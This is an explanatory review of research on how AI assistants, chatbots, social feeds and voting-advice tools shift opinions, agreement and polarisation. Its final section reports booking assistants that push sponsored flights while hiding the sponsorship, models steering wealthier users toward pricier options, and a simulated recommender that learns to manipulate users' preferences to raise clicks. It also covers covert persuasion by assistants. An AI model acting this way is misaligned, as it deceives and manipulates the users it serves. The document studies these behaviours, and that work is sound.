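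The shift appeared even among the about 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. It was also larger than the shift among people who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues think people's opinions follow what they write, for instance because they adjust their views to fit the essay or because the arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. Their experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart.

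The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, genetically modified organisms, fracking or felons' right to vote. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's side. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards didn't reduce the shift.

These results suggest that an assistant can have a substantial effect without holding anything that looks like a debate. They don't show that neutral placement changes opinions, because the suggestions contained arguments. The researchers also told participants to write about the issue, which guaranteed the exposure that Velez and colleagues' covert assistant rarely got.

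Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that a single biased model with many users could shift the opinions of a whole population. This would not necessarily make people agree more, because the average opinion can move while the spread of opinions stays the same.

### Bringing people together

The best-known attempt to produce agreement is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each member writes a few sentences on a question, such as whether voting should be compulsory. One language model drafts 16 statements that the group might accept, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The machine then uses these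 rankings to run a simulated election and keeps the winning statement.

The machine repeats this process to get four statements, which the members themselves then rank. They criticise the winner, the machine uses their criticisms to write new versions, and they rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Their opinions on the question also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only saw what the others had written. But the human mediators, who had no training and came from the same pool as the participants, increased agreement about as much as the machine did, according to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer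 of the experiment. The machine's main advantage may therefore be speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and a person takes several minutes.

The Habermas Machine predicts each member's ranking separately and picks, from only 16 drafts, the statement it expects to do best in the vote. This makes its task more like promotion than like minimising D. People's opinions still moved closer together, even though the machine doesn't search for the statement that would minimise the distance between them.

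Which position people agree on still matters. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that when the team repeated the experiment with a representative UK sample, different groups shifted in the same direction on some topics, so the average opinion on those topics must have shifted too. Good arguments could have caused this, but a mediator that drafts every statement could also use its drafts to lead people toward a position it prefers.

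Discussion can narrow disagreement without any AI. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group before and after the members talked. It shrank by 0.56 scale points in groups whose members had first reflected on the issue with an AI's guidance, and by 0.37 in the control groups. Discussion without the AI thus produced about two thirds as much narrowing. These figures leave out any change during the reflection itself.

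AI can also affect whom people talk to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), participants held four short group discussions, some of them with AI suggestions for their messages, and could change groups between discussions. The suggestions can make people less likely to sort themselves by opinion. This could matter over time, because people with opposing views can influence one another only if they stay in contact.

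*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested agreement more directly by giving a chatbot the goal of moving people to the middle. In the first experiment, 811 Americans placed themselves on a seven-point scale from ending all support for Ukraine to doing whatever it takes to help it win. The midpoint was to keep support at its current level, and people who had already chosen it could not take part. GPT-4o then had six minutes to persuade each person to choose the midpoint, using a different set of arguments for people on each side of it.

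The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points more than in a control group, a difference more than large enough to be statistically significant. The effect was still significant a month later. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative fell by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. Most people didn't change their answer.

Walter's chatbot promoted the same option to everyone. That option lay between the two sides, so promoting it also produced agreement. The chatbot still needed information about which side each person was on to choose its arguments.

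A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a bonus, and with a page listing the same arguments. Walter found no significant difference among the three. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, much of the effect seems to come from the arguments themselves.

### Closer opinions, unchanged feelings

People whose opinions move closer don't necessarily think better of each other. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on the role of teachers' political views in schools (1,819). Some people read one message, either generic or written for someone with their characteristics, and others had a six-turn conversation. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and neither the tailored messages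 nor the conversations were clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

Argyle and colleagues also asked whether people saw those who disagreed with them as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, this hardly changed, even though the participants' opinions had become more moderate. On schools, respect rose significantly only after a conversation. Argyle and colleagues suggest this was because the chatbot often argued for tolerance of diversity when discussing schools, and so promoted respect along with the policy. In their earlier work, by contrast, AI help with the tone of a political conversation increased respect without changing anyone's position.

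Walter's results were similarly mixed. The Ukraine chatbot made people say they understood the other side better, but didn't make them feel significantly warmer toward that side. After the immigration chatbot, people saw their opponents' morals as more like their own, but gave them no more money when asked to divide a dollar. People's experience of a discussion may be equally hard to improve. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), members of small groups allocating money to charity felt no more satisfied or heard with an AI facilitator than without one.

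### Driving people apart

The closest test of this aim is *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people. Some had conversations with GPT-4 meant to strengthen their views on issues such as housing and immigration, others had conversations meant to weaken their views, and a third group had a non-political conversation. The weakening conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days. The strengthening conversations had no detectable effect.

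This is encouraging for anyone who fears that chatbots will harden existing divisions. But people can move to a more extreme position without feeling surer of it, just as they can become surer that the congestion charge is a bad idea without rating it any lower. People who already hold a view may also have heard most of the arguments for it, in which case a chatbot with new ones might have more effect.

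Walter's first experiment provides weaker evidence. The control group's chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their position, and the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change. However, the chatbot was also told to avoid changing anyone's opinion, so it wasn't set up to push them further apart. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it's unclear whether the chatbot made people more confident.

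No researchers appear to have published an experiment in which they told a chatbot to push supporters and opponents of a policy toward opposite extremes and then measured the gap between them. None of the chatbots in these experiments tried to make people dislike the other side, an aim that researchers have studied with social media feeds instead.

However, there is good reason to think a chatbot could divide people who start out undecided, just by arguing for the policy with half of them and against it with the rest. Velez and colleagues did something like this with their neutral participants, choosing at random which side the chatbot would take. They don't report this group's results separately, but the open conversation worked at least as well on people near the middle of the scale as on those further out. Creating a disagreement may therefore be no harder than promoting a policy, even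 if widening an existing disagreement is harder.

### The effects on one scale

The studies use different scales, so the table gives each effect as a percentage of the distance between the two ends of the scale. On a five-point scale, that distance is four points, so a half-point effect is 12.5%.

| Study | What the AI did | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for one position in conversation | 9% to 10.5% |
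| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for one position in a short message | 6% to 7% |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly against each person's view | 12% |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly against each person's view | 1% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested phrases favouring one side | About 12% |
| Argyle and colleagues | Argued against each person's view | 2.5% to 4% |
| Walter | Argued for the midpoint | 6.5% |

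The same movement in opinion gives a larger number when it is measured as a share of voters. The 12% movement after Velez and colleagues' open conversation corresponds to the 21-point shift in support for a basic income, because many people were so close to the dividing line that a small movement took them across it. The 20-point effect in Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment is also measured as a share of people, so it shouldn't be compared with the 9% to 10.5% in the first row.

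Attempts to move people toward the middle shifted opinions by an amount within the range for one-sided persuasion. GPT-4o moved people 6.5% toward the middle in Walter's experiment and about 9% toward one side in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. This difference is weak evidence about which aim is harder, because Walter's conversations were shorter, the issues and countries were different, and someone one step from the midpoint could move only one step closer to it.

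### Who moves

Pushing everyone's opinion in the same direction can bring people's views closer together or move them further apart, depending on who responds more. Suppose half of a city's residents rate the congestion charge at 70 out of 100 and the other half rate it at 30, and an assistant argues for the charge to all of them. If the opponents move up by 12 points and the supporters by 4, the gap falls from 40 points to 32. If the supporters move up by 12 and the opponents by 4, the gap grows to 48. The average rises by 8 points in both cases.

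More generally, if x is a person's starting opinion and m is how far they move, then

variance of opinions afterwards = variance of x + variance of m + 2 × covariance of x and m.

The covariance is negative when people who start out opposed move the most, which narrows the spread, and positive when supporters move the most, which widens it. The variance of m can only widen the spread. If everyone starts at 50 and the assistant persuades a random half of them to move to 60, it creates disagreement where there was none. A strong enough push must narrow the spread, because nobody can move past the end of the scale.

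Opponents sometimes move more than supporters. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots shifted American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100. The chatbots were particularly effective with voters who opposed the candidate, such as Trump supporters who heard the case for Harris. That would narrow the gap in how the two sides see Harris.

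Velez and colleagues' open conversation allows a rough comparison of the three aims. It moved supporters of a basic income 0.42 standard deviations against the policy and opponents 0.22 in favour. The table is based on the assumptions that the two groups are the same size and that people's views do not change when a chatbot argues for what they already believe. Positive numbers mean movement toward supporting a basic income.

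| What the chatbot argues | Supporters | Opponents | Average opinion | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, to everyone | 0 | +0.22 | +0.11 | −0.22 |
| Against the policy, to everyone | −0.42 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Against each person's view | −0.42 | +0.22 | −0.10 | −0.64 |
| For each person's view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these assumptions, every one-sided push also produces some agreement, arguing against each person's view produces the most, and widening the gap is impossible. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people don't move when they hear arguments for a view they already hold. If supporters moved by more than 0.22 when they heard the case for a basic income, promoting the policy to everyone would widen the gap. The experiment on strengthening attitudes makes small shifts plausible, but it measured confidence, and Velez and colleagues never had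 the chatbot argue for a view that someone already held.

### A fair comparison of the three aims

No experiment has compared promotion, agreement and disagreement under equal effort. The strengthening and weakening experiment comes closest, because it used one model and similar conversations for opposite goals, but it had no group in which everyone heard the case for the same position. The calculation from Velez and colleagues' data uses assumed values where a proper comparison would need measured ones.

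It would take an issue on which people were fairly evenly divided and few were at either extreme, so that they had room to move in both directions. The researchers would record everyone's opinion and then assign people at random to five groups:

- The chatbot argues for the policy, whatever the person thinks.
- The chatbot argues against the policy, whatever the person thinks.
- The chatbot tries to move each person toward the middle.
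- The chatbot tries to move each person further toward their own side, and takes a random side with anyone who is neutral.
- The chatbot discusses something unrelated.

Promotion needs two groups, one for each position, because opinions may be easier to move in one direction than the other, as they were on a basic income. To keep the effort equal, every group would need the same model and length of conversation, and the chatbot would need the same knowledge of each person's starting opinion, even in the groups where it promotes one position to everybody. The instructions should state the goal and leave the tactics to the model. Otherwise, a difference between groups might arise because the researchers wrote better instructions for one aim than for another.

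Every group would answer the same questions immediately and again some weeks later, covering their views on the policy, how confident they were and how they felt about people who disagreed. The researchers could then compare how far each group moved on average in the direction the chatbot was aiming for, which measures the different aims in the same unit. They should also report the average opinion and the gap between the sides, since an influencer cares about those. With two equally large sides, an estimate of the gap has twice the standard error of an estimate of the average, so detecting a change of the same size takes about four times as many people. When both sides move as intended, the gap changes by the sum of their movements, which makes up for the larger error.

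The researchers could run the same five groups again with an assistant that uses only placement. That would show whether placement can change opinions, which none of the experiments above tested.

Having a chatbot try to drive one group's opinions apart is ethically problematic, which may be one reason nobody has run the experiment. Researchers normally explain a deception to participants afterwards, but in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, explaining it did not reduce the shift in opinions. A minor local issue would be safer than immigration, but people's opinions may be easier to change on an issue they have hardly thought about.

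## Evidence from deployed feeds and chatbots

Companies already run systems that choose what hundreds of millions of people see, and researchers can study their effects without building a chatbot. A social media feed is a form of choice-set control. Software picks the few hundred posts a person will scroll past from far more than anyone could read. Many posts contain arguments, so a feed can spread an opinion by determining whose arguments people see, even if the software makes none itself.

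### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed changed the order, hid some posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after this period, and about 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

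About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The random assignment therefore created two experiments. One tested switching the algorithm on, among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the other tested switching it off, among the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed. The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with people who kept their old feed.

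| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

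All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the right-hand column are.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This shift is about a third as large as the effect of Velez and colleagues' open conversation and more than three times the effect of their eight weeks of covert argument. The comparison is rough because the issues and participants were different. The feed also had an advantage over the covert assistant, because about half of the posts in the algorithmic feed were political, while the assistant rarely had an opportunity to mention its subject.

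Party identification and affective polarization did not change detectably. The main analysis combines the two in one measure, which fell by 0.004 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on. The reported p-value implies that any true effect was probably smaller than about 0.04 standard deviations, a third of the shift in opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%. The political tilt was small. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, and liberal posts made up 33% and 32%.

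This tilt doesn't show that anyone at X wanted to make users more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. Software that promotes whatever gets the most reactions could produce the same tilt if conservative activists' posts happened to get more reactions.

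### Why switching it off changed nothing

Switching the algorithm off for seven weeks did not appear to make people less conservative, even though switching it on for the same period appeared to make them more so. In the group that switched it off, the index moved by only 0.017 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. This group was three times as large as the other, so the estimate is precise enough to make a reversal of even 0.03 standard deviations unlikely.

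Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people follow accounts they discover through the algorithm and keep following them after switching it off. To test this, they looked at what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points (60%) higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who never switched.

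This may explain why earlier experiments found no political effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reported that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but became neither more nor less polarised in their views on issues or their feelings about the parties. In a companion experiment, Nyhan and colleagues cut the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarisation either (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

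Both experiments changed the feeds of people who had used Meta's algorithms for years. The algorithms could already have influenced which accounts those people followed and what they believed. The experiments therefore show that a few months of a different feed don't undo any effects that years of the old one had, but they don't rule out such effects. Facebook also changed its algorithm during the election period, as Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out, so the comparison group may not have seen the usual feed.

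Researchers have found some effects from leaving a platform altogether, which removes both the algorithm and the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another experiment, deactivation during the 2020 election reduced net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

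The lopsided result on X has a second possible explanation. People with the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and may react differently from other users to new content. They were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after they reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that reweighting can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

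### Did the feed find it harder to polarise people?

In the X experiment, people's opinions shifted but affective polarization didn't. This doesn't establish that shifting a population's opinions is easier than polarising it, because the algorithm was not shown to be aiming at either outcome. The lack of polarization would be evidence of difficulty only if someone had been trying to polarise people.

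The two results also concern different kinds of outcome. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary of the experiment that opinions about current events may change faster than party loyalties or feelings about the other side. Comparing a shift with a division would require knowing what happened to the spread of opinions on the same issues. Gauthier and colleagues' main results don't include this, but there are signs that the spread grew.

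The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Democrats made up 46% of the whole sample. If they made up the same share of those who started with the chronological feed, and their views did not move at all, everyone else must have moved about 0.22 standard deviations to produce an average shift of 0.12. The gap between the two groups would then have widened by 0.22, nearly twice the average shift. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably, so this calculation shows only that the results are compatible with a substantial increase in disagreement.

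The effect on attitudes toward the Trump investigations also appeared to be concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters. Gauthier and colleagues infer this because the effect was larger for the aspects of the belief that fewer people held. Influence that mostly moves people who already lean that way increases the spread of opinion.

Differences in exposure don't explain whose opinions changed. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content that Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2% of what Republicans and independents saw. Democrats' feeds changed more, but their opinions changed less. An influencer who shows everyone more of the same material can therefore both promote an opinion and divide the population, because only some people are receptive to it.

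Affective polarization does change when someone selects posts to change it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, or hostility to the other party. For ten days, it moved these posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt a little over 2 points warmer toward the opposing party, and people who saw more felt a little over 2 points colder. The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

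Two points is a small change for one person, but Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of change in feelings in the United States. It happened in ten days, without any new content. The effects in the two directions were about the same size, so driving people apart was apparently no harder than bringing them together, at least for feelings, with this method and over this period.

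This is some of the best evidence available on agreement and disagreement, because the researchers used the same method to pursue opposite aims. They didn't test promotion. An equivalent test would have moved posts in favour of one policy up everyone's feed and measured support for that policy.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

A chatbot that recommends a political party controls which options people see more directly than a feed does, because it names a few parties and leaves out the rest. Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four chatbots (*AP warns*, 2025). *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) identifies them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. The authority gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. It compared their answers with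 the results from Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that ask users roughly 30 questions and match their answers to the parties' positions.

The chatbots put either the far-right PVV, led by Geert Wilders, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, first in more than 56% of cases. One chatbot did so in over 80%. The chatbots recommended D66, a centrist liberal party, and the centre-right VVD much less often. They almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB first, even when a profile exactly matched those parties' views.

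The two parties' popularity does not explain the 56%, because the profiles did not reflect how popular each party was. Polls gave the two parties 20% and 16% of the vote, or 36% together, according to GMA News' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*. But there were 15 parties in parliament, and if each had the same number of profiles, only 2 in 15, or about 13%, belonged to these two. Even if the chatbots matched all of those correctly, they must also have matched about half of the other parties' profiles to one of the two. For the most lopsided chatbot, the same calculation gives about three quarters.

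Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side "kind of sucked up all the votes in that corner". He suggested that a language model picks a party that fits the voter's general direction and seems a safe choice, but doesn't distinguish between parties with similar views. Prominence can't fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. The authority attributes the problem to how chatbots work, and nobody has shown that a company wanted to help either party.

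Voting tools can avoid this kind of bad advice. Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that Michel Schimpf and other researchers launched before Germany's 2025 election, answers questions from party manifestos and tells the user when a party has not addressed a point. Schimpf concedes that a determined user can still push it into biased answers. Kieskompas and StemWijzer show where the parties stand relative to one another, so voters can see a close second that they would miss if they got only the name of the best match.

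### Promotion and division at once

The Dutch authority said the chatbots gave a "highly distorted and polarised view" of politics (Al Jazeera, *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*, 2025). The chatbots' advice was certainly promotion, because two parties gained at the expense of the others. Whether it was also divisive depends on how divisiveness is measured.

Suppose four voters would ideally choose four different parties, at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. A chatbot instead sends the two on the left to the party at 2 and the two on the right to the party at 8. If everyone follows the advice, the variance of their positions rises from 5 to 9, because the two voters nearest the centre move outwards. Yet Tomlinson and Benson's D falls from 12 to 8, because all six pairs of voters disagreed completely before the advice and only four do afterwards.

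D falls because it treats any two parties as equally different, however close their positions are. It would therefore show more agreement in a country that had just lost its political centre. For elections, a measure that accounts for the distance between options is closer to what people mean by division.

The example also shows why an audit can't reveal an influencer's aim. Someone who wanted to help those two parties would give much the same advice as someone who wanted to draw voters away from the centre, and a model that nobody instructed to do either apparently gives similar advice too.

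### Denmark and the Dutch municipalities

The pattern was different in Denmark. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026, around the time of a general election, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). They first gave the models the questionnaires that Danish newspapers and broadcasters use for candidates. The answers placed all the models at or to the left of the political centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

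The researchers then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots which party each should support. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre (a traditional governing party) first for any voter.

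A model's own answers to political questions are a poor guide to which parties it will promote. The Danish models leaned left, but two of the three parties they over-recommended were not on the left. One of the three was a centre party, so chatbots don't always push voters toward two opposite poles. In both the Dutch and Danish results, a few parties got far more recommendations than they should have, and others got none.

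The Dutch data protection authority ran a second audit of chatbots before the municipal elections of March 2026. Its main complaint was that they ignore local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections* (2026). This amounts to removing options, which the 2020 theorem doesn't cover. A resident who supports a local party may know that a chatbot's list is incomplete, but someone who has just moved to the town probably doesn't.

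Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (2026), a memo for the Dutch interior minister, summarises local news reports that AI-generated voting aids had shown parties that did not exist and raised topics that municipal councils don't control. The developer of one of them, keus.nl, took it offline, saying it still had too many defects. According to the memo, the ministry cannot ban or regulate such tools, though it has begun talks with the large chatbot providers.

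### From advice to votes

All these audits measure what chatbots recommend to invented voters. The recommendations would affect an election only if real voters asked for advice, got similar answers, and voted differently because of them.

Few people seem to ask chatbots for voting advice. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reported that 17.2% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those over 54. Actual use may be higher or lower than these stated intentions. Only a tiny share of Claude conversations include a request for a voting recommendation, but this may still be consistent with the survey, because someone who talks to a chatbot every day needs to ask only once before an election.

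If a tenth of voters ask a chatbot for voting advice and a fifth of those switch parties as a result, 2% of votes change. In the 150-seat Dutch parliament, that is three seats, which could decide who gets the first chance to form a government. The one-in-five figure is invented because no audit has measured how many people switch.

The Dutch election result shows no sign of a large effect. D66 narrowly finished first, and the chatbots' two favourites both lost seats, with the PVV falling from 37 to 26 and GroenLinks-PvdA from 25 to 20. The CDA, which the chatbots almost never recommended, rose from 5 to 18. The favourites might have lost more seats without the chatbots, so the result can't rule out an effect of a few seats, but it does show that other influences on the vote were much stronger.

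An experiment could measure the missing step by randomly giving real voters either a chatbot's usual advice or a corrected version, then asking them later how they voted. This would be much easier to justify than trying to divide people, since one group would get the advice the chatbot already gives and the other would get better advice.

### How far could a platform move its users?

Audits describe what a system does now, and the X experiment measured the effect of one particular algorithm. Neither tells us how far a company could move people if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to define this, originally to help regulators judge whether a digital platform is too dominant. Their measure is

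P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the platform, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what user u does or thinks under the platform's current policy, z_f(u) is what the same user would do or think if the platform took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. E is the expected value, since people's behaviour is partly random. Performative power is the greatest average change the platform could cause.

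Someone using this definition has to specify which actions count and which outcome matters. A search engine might have great power over which links people click but very little over how they vote. Power also depends on the alternatives, because a change to one service will affect people's final choices less if they can easily check another.

The average distance people move gives the three aims a common unit, whereas the number of people promoted and D are in different units. Suppose four residents rate a congestion charge at 4, 4, 6 and 6 out of 10. An assistant could raise every rating by one point, to 5, 5, 7 and 7, push the two sides apart, to 3, 3, 7 and 7, or bring everyone to 5. Each resident moves by one point in all three cases, so the average distance is 1. But the gap between the two sides stays at 2 points in the first case, doubles in the second and disappears in the third. A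 researcher could consider only the actions that serve one aim at a time, and ask whether a platform can move people further in one of these ways than in the others.

Any experiment on a real platform gives a lower limit on the platform's power to move opinions. Movements in opposite directions cancel out in the average but not in the distance people move, so the average distance is at least as large as the change in the average. X could therefore move the opinions of users like those who started with the chronological feed by an average of at least 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. Its power was probably greater, because no one had shown that the algorithm in the experiment was designed to change users' politics.

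Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the idea to search rankings in *An Engine Not a Camera*. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results before they saw them. Because the extension did this at random, a difference in clicks could only come from the arrangement. On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by roughly 40%. When the extension also added advertisements and shopping boxes, the result lost more than half of its clicks.

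These effects are far larger than those Salvi and colleagues found for placement in their bookshop. One reason may be that people expect a search engine to put the best result first, so they click on it without reading much further. The bookshop's customers saw five descriptions together and were choosing a book to own. Clicking a link also doesn't commit a person to anything. The search experiment did not measure what people believed after reading the page.

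Researchers could use the same method on an assistant. An extension might swap the order of the parties in a chatbot's answer, or put back a party that the chatbot left out, and researchers could then survey people about which party they prefer. No one appears to have published such a measurement, though Velez and colleagues' study of a working assistant comes closest. That assistant's covert arguments were weak, but performative power depends on the most effective action available, so their weakness is weak evidence of how far an assistant could move people with another strategy.

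## When the AI has objectives of its own

Suppose an assistant keeps recommending a congestion charge to residents who ask about transport. The company that deployed it may have told it to. Training may have given it an unintended bias. It may have learned that users who read about the charge come back more often. Or it may be using each conversation to try to get the charge adopted. An audit could find the same lists in all four cases, but the cause affects which of the three aims the system will serve and what would stop the recommendations.

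### An operator's instruction

The most direct evidence concerns operators, the companies that deploy a model in their own products. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington, tested what models do when an operator's interests conflict with a user's. Twenty-three models acted as booking assistants and chose between a sponsored flight and an otherwise equal one at little more than half the price. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates ranged from 28% to 83%, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest.

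In a second experiment, the user asked for a particular unsponsored flight, and the assistant knew of a sponsored alternative. Mentioning the alternative added an option to the user's choice set. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it every time, and GPT-5.1 did so about 94% of the time when it reasoned before answering. Grok also described the sponsored flight more favourably in about 95% of those cases, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

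The models mostly promoted the products that earned the operator money. When Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. Some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate. Even so, the pattern looks more like a general tendency to favour sponsors than an attempt to maximise the operator's revenue.

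Users can resist this kind of steering quite easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user's request of about twenty words removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except when the products were harmful. But the user has to think of making the request, and few people will if they have no reason to doubt the recommendation.

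Operators have a growing incentive to give such instructions. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes OpenAI's launch of advertising in February 2026, when users could avoid the ads by paying for a higher tier or accepting fewer free messages a day. Selling ads gives a company a reason to bias its assistant's answers, though it doesn't require the company to do so. The law may not treat the assistant as the user's representative. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that a shop's assistant that declines to give information about a competitor's product would legally be an agent of the shop.

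### A bias left by training

A model can favour some options without being told to. The evidence is indirect, because researchers usually observe the preference and infer that training produced it. Wu and colleagues told some models to act only in the customer's interest. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. The operator's instruction to serve the customer can't explain why these two models favoured the sponsored flight.

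Nobody asked the models to treat rich and poor customers differently, either. Only 8 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight to poorer users more than half the time. When models reasoned before answering, they recommended it to richer users more often, by about 17.5 percentage points on average, but the average rate for poorer users showed no clear change. Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon found something similar in 325,000 trials with 13 models, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users. A system can therefore personalise the options it shows, and lead groups to choose differently, without having any aim.

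Unlike a goal, a bias of this kind gives an assistant no reason to adjust its advice according to the results. An assistant that leaned toward the congestion charge would give the same advice whether 20% or 80% of residents supported it. One trying to get the charge adopted would have reason to stop, or change its approach, once a safe majority was in favour.

### A strategy learned from users' reactions

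Companies can also train a system on how users respond. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. If the reward counts a user's clicks over a long period, the system can get more reward by changing what the user likes than by satisfying their existing preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) demonstrated this with a simulated news service in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The service made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. Based on research into social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that the simulated users would become more attached to their own side when they saw articles from the opposing one.

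The system learned to first identify each user's political leaning. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, before switching to left-wing ones for the second half of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked.

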